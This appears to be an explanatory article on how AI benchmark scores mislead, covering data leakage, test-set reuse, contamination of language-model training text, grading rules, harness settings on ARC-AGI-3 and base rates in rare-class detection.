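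Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, did find higher scores on leaked cases. They examined tests in which a model answers questions about microscope slides of tumours. Most of the slides, for training and testing alike, come from one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. One popular training set includes 92.3% of the patients in one of the tests and 100% of those in another. The team ran a published model, WSI-LLaVA, on the test with 92.3% overlap and compared its accuracy on patients who were in its training data with its accuracy on patients who were not:

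| Part of the test | Patients in the training data | New patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the four comparisons as independent, but the endometrial cases appear in two of them. The groups of new patients are also small, and one more correct answer among the 14 microscopy items would have nearly closed the largest gap. The results are in the direction expected from leakage, but they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. Comparisons between models are even less useful for estimating it. A model with no overlapping patients scored 81.2% on this test, WSI-LLaVA scored 82.5%, and a model with 94.3% overlap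 scored 46.5%.

The two audits made different comparisons, which may be why only one found a gap. Vangala and colleagues removed duplicate images, while Zhang and colleagues compared patients in the training data with patients who weren't in it. The models and tasks also differed.

Splitting the data by patient can still leave a leak. In one of the slide tests, no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, but every hospital in the test set had also supplied training slides. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. Zhang and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could usually identify the hospital a slide came from, using only the numbers that represent the slide in two leading models. If one hospital mostly treats one kind of cancer, a model can use that hospital's staining to guess the diagnosis. Only a test at hospitals that supplied no development data rules this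 out.

### Choosing the best version on the test set

Leakage can also happen when the development and test sets share no cases at all. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of its essay detector, each truly right on 96% of essays. It scores all 20 on the same 500 test essays and advertises the best result. Each score varies by chance around 96%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of

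√(0.96 × 0.04 / 500) = 0.00876, or 0.876 percentage points.

If the versions make their errors independently, the best of 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value on average. A normal approximation puts the expected winning score at 96 + 1.87 × 0.876, or about 97.6%, and an exact calculation gives 97.5%. A single version has about a 15% chance of scoring 97% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will is about 96%. On 500 new essays, the company should expect the winner to score 96%.

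A larger test set shrinks the effect. With 5,000 essays, the best version would score about 96.5%. Versions of one product also usually share many mistakes, which shrinks the effect too. If every pair of versions has a score correlation of 0.75, the expected excess halves, and the best of 20 would score about 96.8% on 500 essays.

The company can avoid the problem by using its validation data to choose the best of the 20 versions, then running that version once on the test set. If it dislikes the result and goes back to improve the tool, those test essays have become development data, and it needs new ones for the next test.

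*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measures how much different leaks add to a model's score. It uses 2,047 public datasets in table form, where each row is a case and the model predicts one of two outcomes. Half of the datasets have about 1,900 rows or fewer. Roth ran each analysis correctly and then with a single leak, dividing the data the same way both times, and recorded the change in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

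| Leak | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting a scaler on all the data, including the test rows | 0.000 |
| Using the test rows to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Copying 10% of the test rows into the training data | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Reporting the best of 10 model configurations on the test set | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 |

A scaler puts columns such as age and income on a common scale, usually by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. Textbooks warn against calculating the average and spread from all the rows, including the test rows. Roth agrees, but the harm is tiny because an average over many rows barely changes when the test rows are included, and it contains no labels. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Someone who tries ten seeds and reports the best result is choosing the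 luckiest of ten models of about equal quality, as in the essay example.

Some of the 0.040 gain from picking configurations comes from finding a better model, because the program in Roth's correct runs picked a configuration at random. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain at around 2,000 rows, but only a tenth at 10,000 rows. This estimate assumes that the gain from picking seeds is pure luck, and that luck adds the same amount when picking configurations. In a second experiment, picking the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests, a common type of model, and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same result with every seed. If 0.016 is closer to the true effect of luck, luck would explain less than half of the 0.040.

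Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similar pattern in 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Scaling the inputs using all the data changed the score by almost nothing, and copying a fifth of the test rows into training added 0.015. Using the test labels to help choose the input columns added 0.019. Replacing a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its members added 0.024 when the average included test cases. With logistic regression and only about two members per category, the gain rose to 0.059, because a test case's own answer then makes up much of the average. Both studies used fairly simple models on tables, so the size of these effects may be different for images or text.

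### What happened with ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models. Recht and colleagues called reuse of the test set an unlikely explanation, but later papers, including those by Roth and by Vangala and colleagues, often cite the drop as evidence that reuse had inflated the scores.

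They reasoned that if tuning on the old photographs had inflated the scores, later models, which had been through more rounds of it, should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones. Later models tended to lose less than earlier ones. A model that scored one point higher than another on the old test tended to score about 1.1 points higher on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Their earlier experiment with the small photographs of CIFAR-10, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had led them to the same conclusion.

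Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the models regained almost exactly their original scores. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) suggests why the new set could differ. The team had matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of crowd workers who agreed that an image showed its label. Because a limited number of workers judged each image, that share was only a rough estimate, and some images passed by luck and were less clear than they seemed.

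The effect of selecting the best-scoring model also seems too small to explain the drop. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the score of a model that is 80% accurate has a standard deviation of 0.18 points, so picking the best of 1,000 equally good models would add only about 0.6 points. Tuning directly on the test images can add more, but if that were the cause, it would be odd for the most heavily tuned models to lose the least.

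### Information from the future

A test case may include information that won't exist when the product has to give its answer. A model that predicts loan defaults would do very well on the test if it had a column for the number of reminder letters, because lenders send those after a borrower stops paying. One of the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed had a related fault: some of its input columns were proxies for the outcome. Checking for this requires finding out when each column's value became known.

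A split can also put cases from the same period in both the training and test sets. If both contain fraud cases from March, the model is tested on tricks it has already been trained on, but in use it will face April's. Training on everything before a certain date and testing on everything after it avoids this. Roth compared this method with a random split on 14 datasets that had genuine dates, keeping the amount of training data equal. The random split gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, though only eight of the 14 datasets showed any increase. Date splits therefore matter most where the cases change over time, as fraud does.

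Even a date split can fail if the model learned from other data covering the test period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in general-purpose forecasting models, which train on many unrelated series, such as share prices and electricity demand. A model trained on German share prices from early 2020, which include the pandemic crash, may reproduce the crash when it forecasts American share prices for the same weeks, even if it never trained on American prices. To prevent this, all the training data must end before the test period begins.

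Meyer and colleagues also checked which of 401 datasets had been used in developing 22 of these models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train or tune any of them, so very few can provide a fair comparison of all 22. Comparing dataset names is not a reliable way to find overlap, because one dataset of electricity use appears under three names in different collections, and two collections have datasets of car rides with the same name but different contents.

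### Test questions in a language model's training text

Developers train large language models on text from much of the web, where researchers also publish test questions and answers. Outsiders can rarely check for overlap, because few companies release their training text. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, could check Tabula-8B, a language model that makes predictions from tables, because its developers had published the roughly four million tables they trained it on.

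Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on a dataset about women's employment. Gorla and Puduppully found all 753 test rows in the training data, along with their answers. The column names differed slightly between the two copies, so a search for exact text could have missed the match.

In another dataset, the task is to predict the day of the week on which somebody exercised, given the date. The researchers found none of its records in the training data, but when they searched for one of its dates together with the right weekday, they found 844 matches in unrelated tables. The model scored 99.4%. It's debatable whether this is leakage, since knowing that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday is real knowledge. But the score is poor evidence for the developers' claim that the model has a general ability to make predictions from tables.

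Gorla and Puduppully concentrated on the datasets with the highest scores and found contamination in eight of the top ten, so their search can't show how common it is among the rest. Comparing Tabula-8B with a second model gives better evidence that contamination raised the scores. The second model had the same starting point but was trained on general instructions and examples of the answer format instead of the four million tables. Tabula-8B was 17.9 points more accurate on 12 financial datasets, a type whose records the researchers had repeatedly found in the training data. The two models were level on 14 other datasets with the same answer format.

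The essay company faces this problem if its detector is a chatbot following a set of instructions. The chatbot may have been trained on human essays from the web and may recognize them. This is most likely with essays written before chatbots existed, which are also the ones most certain to be human. Essays written after the chatbot's training data ends would avoid the problem, but it is less certain that people wrote them.

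### Sequestered tests

A more reliable protection is never to publish the test cases. In a sequestered test, an outside body holds the cases, runs each product on them and reports the score. Some forecasting competitions go further by using events that haven't happened yet. Meyer and colleagues cite the M6 competition, which scored forecasts against future prices of financial assets.

NIST's AITE programme (Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation), launched in July 2026, runs tests of this kind. According to NIST's road map (2026), data providers supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and model providers submit models. Participation is voluntary. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. The first three use images or video: measurements of quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single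 electrons), pictures of small regions of the genome, and events that matter for public safety. For the quantum dot test, NIST's *AITE Test Results* page lists an "Example Model 1" with a mean squared error, rather than an accuracy, of 0.27. This is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the experts' labels.

In AITE, makers also don't score their own systems, so they can't choose a flattering measure or leave out hard cases. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organization that submitted it, so a company can't hide a bad score.

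However, outsiders can't inspect sealed test cases. Larson and Leach found the wrong labels and duplicates in RVL-CDIP because they could read every page, and the audits of brain scans and tumour slides also relied on public data. NIST protects AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. If a tenth of the labels in a sealed test were wrong, a model provider would get a lower score and have no way to find out why. Outsiders also couldn't check whether file properties alone predict the answers.

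Sealing the data doesn't prevent every kind of leakage. A hospital might contribute unpublished scans from patients whose other scans are already public. Developers can also learn from the scores. If a company submits 20 versions to a sealed test of 500 cases and advertises the best, it gains as much from luck as it would on its own test set. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting how often developers may submit, and dividing the test into a public part and a private part. Outsiders can then check the public part for wrong labels and shortcuts. If the organizers divide the cases at random, by patient where necessary, they can also compare a product's scores on the two parts. A much higher score on the public part would suggest that those cases had been used in development.

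## Deciding what counts as an error

A test with sound labels and no leakage can still give different percentages for the same product, depending on the rules for counting. The testers have to decide what counts as one case, how to treat cases the product didn't answer, and how serious each kind of mistake is. If the product writes text or code, they also have to decide when its work is good enough to pass.

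### What one case is

Makers of transcription software usually measure accuracy by the word. If a program gets 97% of words right and its errors are independent, it gets about 54% (0.97²⁰) of 20-word sentences completely right. The word figure is enough for someone who wants the gist of a meeting, but a court clerk who has to correct every faulty sentence needs the sentence figure.

The choice matters more for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as finding a flight, filling in the form and paying. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete about 74% of ten-step tasks without a mistake (0.97¹⁰). To complete 97% of them without a mistake, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

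Errors usually aren't independent, and the way they cluster changes the result. In 100 tasks of ten steps each, an error rate of 3% means 30 wrong steps. If each falls in a different task, 30 tasks fail and the agent completes 70%. If all 30 fall in the same three tasks, it completes 97%. A figure of 97% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 70% to 97% of tasks, and only a count of finished tasks can narrow that down. (An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than this arithmetic suggests.)

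In medicine, errors can often be counted either per image or per patient. Suppose a program reads scans of 40 slices each and flags a patient if it flags any slice. If its specificity is 97% per slice and errors are independent, only 0.97⁴⁰, or 30%, of healthy patients will have no false alarm. The real share is probably higher, because neighbouring slices look alike and the errors cluster. Sensitivity is higher per patient than per slice, because a tumour that shows on six slices is caught if the program flags any one of them. A maker could therefore make both figures look good by reporting sensitivity per patient and specificity per slice.

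The number of tries is part of the unit too. A product that solves a problem half the time on one try has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent tries. The 97% figure may be fair if the successful attempt is easy to identify, for example with an automatic check, but a customer who gets only one answer should expect 50%.

### Cases left out of the count

Suppose a company gives its product 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The product answers 800, gets 776 right, and declines the other 200 because it is unsure. The company can report an accuracy of 97% (776 of the 800 it answered) or 77.6% (776 of all 1,000). Now suppose a second version guesses on those 200 questions, which have four options each, and gets 50 right.

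| Version | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, of those answered | Right, of all asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 776 | 24 | 200 | 97% | 77.6% |
| Guesses when unsure | 826 | 174 | 0 | 82.6% | 82.6% |

A reader needs both the accuracy on answered questions and the share of questions answered, which researchers call coverage. Guessing can raise the score in the column that counts all questions, so the second version comes out ahead there despite giving seven times as many wrong answers. A product can raise its score in the other column, which counts only answered questions, by declining anything difficult.

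Testers can also subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 points, the product should answer only when that chance is above 75%. Even with a penalty of 1 point, the cautious version scores higher, by 752 points to 652.

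*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested AI legal research tools from the publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. The researchers used a wider definition than a buyer might have read into that claim, counting an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source that didn't support the statement. By that definition, the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The treatment of unanswered questions made a large difference in the study.

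The study put refusals and answers without supporting sources in a third category, "incomplete". Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on 17%. A seller could therefore advertise the same results as 83% free of hallucinations, 79% accurate among complete answers (65 / 82), or 65% accurate. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. These figures are for products sold in 2024 and don't show how accurate the companies' current products are.

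Public leaderboards also have rules for missing answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks AI models on a set of puzzle games, marks any task a model did not complete as incorrect. The research group Epoch AI excludes some cases before testing. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it runs 484 of the 500 problems in that software repair test, because those are the ones it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 387 of them scores 80.0%. On all 500, its score could be anywhere from 77.4%, if it failed the other 16, to 80.6%, if it solved them. This exclusion does little harm to comparisons within Epoch AI's own results, because every model faces the same 484 problems. It is more worrying when a maker drops cases after seeing the product's output, for example by calling them "poor-quality images".

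### Thresholds and the cost of each mistake

At thresholds of 50 and 70, the essay detector had the same accuracy but made different mistakes. Here are those two settings with two more, on the same 500 AI-written and 500 human-written essays:

| Threshold | AI essays missed | Human essays flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 60 | 99.0% | 12.0% | 93.5% |
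| 50 | 15 | 15 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 70 | 28 | 2 | 94.4% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 80.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |

The false positive rate is the share of human essays that the tool flags, or 1 minus the specificity. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against this rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the tool flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the tool flags everything. The curve for a tool that guesses follows the diagonal between those corners, while the curve for a good tool rises steeply at the left edge.

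The area under this curve is the AUC, the ranking measure Roth used to compare leaks. For the essay tool, joining the four points in the table and the two corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.992.

Researchers like AUC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a product has to run at one. An AUC of 0.97 is not an accuracy of 97%. A detector that scored every AI essay 40 and every human essay 20 would have a perfect AUC of 1, but with a threshold of 50 it would flag nothing and be right on half of the essays. AUC also covers settings that no school would use. About 88% of the area under the essay tool's curve lies where the false positive rate is above 12%. Two tools can have the same AUC and perform very differently at the low false positive rates a school could tolerate.

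To choose a threshold, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. The next table shows the weighted total of errors at each threshold, first with both kinds weighted equally and then with one kind counting ten times as much as the other.

| Threshold | Both errors count 1 | False accusation counts 10 | Missed AI essay counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 605 | **110** |
| 50 | **30** | 165 | 165 |
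| 70 | **30** | **48** | 282 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

A school that expels students for cheating should probably use something like the middle column and set the threshold at 70. For a first cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal and a false alarm leads to a second scan, the last column is closer. Accuracy uses the first column, which weights misses and false alarms equally. That is also a choice, though few sellers explain why they made it. A contract whose formula leaves out false alarms gives them a weight of zero. The number of false accusations also depends on how many of the essays come from an AI.

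Accuracy can also leave out something the customer values. With corrected labels, the AI code reviewers that Farrag tested wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix any fault. They wrongly accepted 1.0% and 0.8% of faulty programs, respectively. If ten of every 100 programs were faulty, accuracy would be 96.6% for the verdict alone and 94.6% for the fuller review. But the fuller review also supplies fixes that pass the tests for about nine of the ten faulty programs, and many developers would accept two extra false alarms in return.

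### Grading written answers

The simplest rule for scoring written answers is exact match, which passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. This works for multiple-choice letters and numbers, but in free text it fails "Paris, France" when the reference is "Paris". Testers can loosen the rule to pass any answer that contains the reference, but then "It isn't Paris" also passes.

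Even a yes or no can be hard to extract from a paragraph. Farrag used two programs to read the reviewers' verdicts. One accepted only a first line consisting of yes or no, or an "Answer:" line, while the other took the first yes or no anywhere in the response. They disagreed on 28 answers in the main run. A language model that read those answers without seeing either program's result agreed with the strict program on 13 and the loose one on 11, and classified 4 as unclear. So few disagreements could hardly affect the results of a study that size, but a product that often begins with a preamble could lose many points under a strict rule.

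Longer answers have no single correct wording, so testers often grade them with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't include. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, for grading replies to 5,000 conversations about health. Suppose a reply earns 7 points for urging the patient to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about allergies, and loses 5 for recommending a dangerous dose. A reply that urges the call and recommends the dose, but doesn't ask about allergies, gets 2 of 10 possible points, or 20%. A different panel might deduct 10 points for the dose, and the same reply would then score below zero.

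Human experts can apply a rubric well, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, so it uses a language model, GPT-4.1, as the grader and compares its decisions with those of physicians. It measures agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to criteria a reply met and criteria it didn't. Perfect agreement scores 1, guessing scores about 0.5, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. In five of the seven subject areas, the model agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did. Much of the gap between 0.71 and 1 must therefore come from disagreement among the physicians, which no grader can remove.

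A model grader's mistakes move the score in a predictable way. Suppose a product is right on 940 of 1,000 questions, and the grader passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. It passes 940 + 30 = 970, and a product that is 94% accurate becomes one that is "97% accurate". In general, if *a* is the true accuracy, *p* the share of right answers that the grader passes and *q* the share of wrong answers that it passes:

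measured accuracy = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × *q*

This grader halves every product's measured error rate. A competitor with a true accuracy of 90% would score 95%, so a four-point lead would shrink to two. If the grader is more lenient towards one product's style, for example because its answers are longer or more confident, *q* differs between the products and the ranking can change as well.

The usual evidence for a grader is how often it agrees with experts. This grader agrees with a perfect expert on all 940 right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones, which is 97% of the total, yet it misses half of the errors. A buyer should therefore ask what share of wrong answers it catches. A random 100 of the 970 passed answers will include only about three wrong ones, so estimating *q* requires re-marking at least a few hundred.

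Graders can also be too strict. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 study by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. Simulations confirmed which versions were correct. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. A grader that rejects 59% of right answers and nearly all wrong ones would give the 94% product a score of about 39%.

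Farrag also used models as graders, to judge whether reviewers' explanations identified the real defect in a program, and took two precautions that others could copy. No model graded explanations from its own vendor's model. The graders also correctly sorted all the control explanations, which were known to be right or wrong and included 30 that attributed the defect to a correct line of the same program. The graders judged that 99.5% of the reviewers' explanations identified the defect. The control results make gross grading errors unlikely, but real explanations can be wrong in subtler ways than the controls.

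### Grading code by running it

Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it. The best-known benchmark that does this is SWE-bench, released in 2023, which uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the rest check that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

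The rule is less objective than it sounds, because the original programmers wrote the tests to check their own repair. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. It published these as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting these scores in February 2026.

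OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions. A model that fixes the bug and calls its function something else fails.
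- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description left out. One repair to a mathematics library had settled three separate bug reports, and the model received only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly, then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, so about 16% of the whole test was unfair or close to impossible. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

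Some models could pass the unfair problems anyway because they had memorized the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly specified in the problem statement. The model wrote in its reasoning that the setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the increase in the best score over six months.

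To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. The share of faulty tests among the other 362 is probably much lower. Because of this choice, the audit could find good repairs that the tests rejected but was poorly suited to finding bad repairs that they accepted, which also exist. Farrag cites research from 2026 in which many repairs that passed SWE-bench tests behaved differently from the original programmers' version, and earlier work on another coding test, HumanEval, in which extra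 tests exposed solutions that the first ones had wrongly passed. So the score could be too low for one reason and too high for two others, and nobody has measured all three together.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of memorized answers. It also pointed to tests with privately written tasks and trained human graders, which cost more.

### How the test setup moves a score

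In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing.

The ARC-AGI-3 percentage compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of cases solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed each level. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

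The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each task and carries out its moves. In the standard harness used by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses a long history to make room for more.

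| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are in ARC Prize's *Results* table. That table doesn't list the harness, but Faisal reports that 81.2% is the highest score on the standard harness, so the table's 97.7% must come from the adapter. The order of the models depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and 2 points behind with the adapter.

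OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness then in use discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

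ARC Prize's table lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, but the July figure comes from the old harness and the September figure matches the result with the adapter. A fairer comparison is between 7.78% and the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra scored on the standard harness. That is still a large improvement in two months, but a reader who compared the two figures in the column would credit the model with the software's effect too.

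A third setting, how long the model reasons before it acts, also affects the score. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The two headline numbers come from different levels, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". At "high", the model scored 54.8% on the standard harness.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general intelligence should need only its own notes. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its products, since customers get those settings. Both positions are reasonable because the two setups measure different things. The adapter is the better guide for someone choosing a finished product that keeps its reasoning. The standard harness shows more about what a model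 can do without its earlier reasoning, but it penalizes models trained to rely on that reasoning. ARC Prize now promises to publish both results with clear labels, but the opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives only the 99.9%.

Neither number necessarily applies to a company that buys the model and writes its own harness. If the essay company tests its detector on whole essays, but a school's software cuts off each submission after the first page, the school is using a setup that nobody has tested.

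## When the thing sought is rare

A tool screens 10,000 cases, of which 300 are positive. It finds 150 of them, misses the other 150 and raises 150 false alarms. It correctly leaves the other 9,550 negative cases unflagged, so it is right on 9,700 cases and has an accuracy of 97%. A tool that never flags anything is right on all 9,700 negative cases, so its accuracy is also 97%.

The tie follows from the formula for accuracy, which is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence:

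| Tool | Prevalence × sensitivity | (1 − prevalence) × specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half | 0.03 × 50% = 1.5% | 0.97 × 98.45% = 95.5% | 97% |
| Never flags | 0.03 × 0% = 0% | 0.97 × 100% = 97% | 97% |

At a prevalence of 3%, the positive cases contribute at most three percentage points to accuracy, however well or badly the tool handles them.

### The baseline for any accuracy figure

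An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, which is the score a tool would get by always giving the most common answer. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a class that makes up 95% of all cases, so a program that always answers with that class is 95% accurate. The baseline is 97% for the screening tool above, but only 50% for the essay test, which has equal numbers of AI and human essays. On 1,000 essays from that test, always answering "human" would produce 500 errors, and the detector makes 30, which is 94% fewer. If only 5% of the essays came from an AI, always answering "human" would produce 50 errors, and a 97% accurate detector would make 40% fewer. At 3%, both would make 30 errors.

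When positives are the minority, the baseline is a tool that never flags anything. Compared with that baseline, each correct flag removes one error and each false alarm adds one, so a tool is more accurate only if more than half of its flags are right. Some useful tools fall short of this. A cancer screening program that finds 290 of 300 tumours and raises 600 false alarms among 9,700 healthy patients is 93.9% accurate, while a program that never flags anyone is 97% accurate. Most hospitals would still prefer the first program.

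A system that never flags anything is also the easiest baseline to beat, so a buyer should ask how well a simple existing method does on the same cases. Logistic regression matched complex models at predicting civil war once researchers removed the data leakage.

### How often a flag is right

How often a flag is right depends on how many students use AI. Bayes' rule, a formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the precision. The share of all essays that are AI-written and flagged is the prevalence times the sensitivity. The share that are human and flagged is the remainder times the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

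precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The essay detector has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At a school where 5% of essays are AI-written, 10,000 essays include 500 by an AI, and the tool flags 485 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,500 human essays, which is 285. So 485 of its 770 flags are right, or 63%. At a prevalence of 1%, the tool flags 97 AI essays and 297 human ones, and only 25% of its flags are right. To reach 97% precision at that prevalence with the same sensitivity, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 3% to about 0.03%.

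The company's test can't reveal this problem, because half of its essays are AI-written. On that test, 97% of flags are right, and the company can truthfully advertise this. The company has a good reason to balance the test: at a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 essays would contain about ten AI-written ones, too few to measure sensitivity. But the precision from a balanced test doesn't apply to a school. The buyer has to recalculate it from the sensitivity, the specificity and the school's own prevalence, which may be a guess.

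Thresholds of 50 and 70 both gave 97% accuracy on the balanced test, but their results differ when AI essays are rarer. When 5% of essays are AI-written, a threshold of 50 gives 97.0% accuracy and 63% precision, while a threshold of 70 gives 99.3% accuracy and 93% precision.

Some detectors display a percentage for each essay, such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that this may be a transformed model score or an estimated share of AI-like sentences. Even a true probability depends on the share of AI-written essays in the collection used to calibrate it. If 98% is correct for a collection that is half AI-written, that score is 49 times as common among AI essays as among human ones. In a collection that is 1% AI-written, the odds that an AI wrote an essay with that score are 49 to 99, a probability of about 33%.

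### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

Researchers have proposed several single numbers to replace accuracy when one class is rare. Balanced accuracy, the measure from the audit of brain scans, gives each class equal weight whatever its size:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. As *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* explains, this kind of average is low whenever either of the two is low, so a tool can't compensate for poor precision by flagging nearly everything. With TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives:

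F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the two-by-two table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

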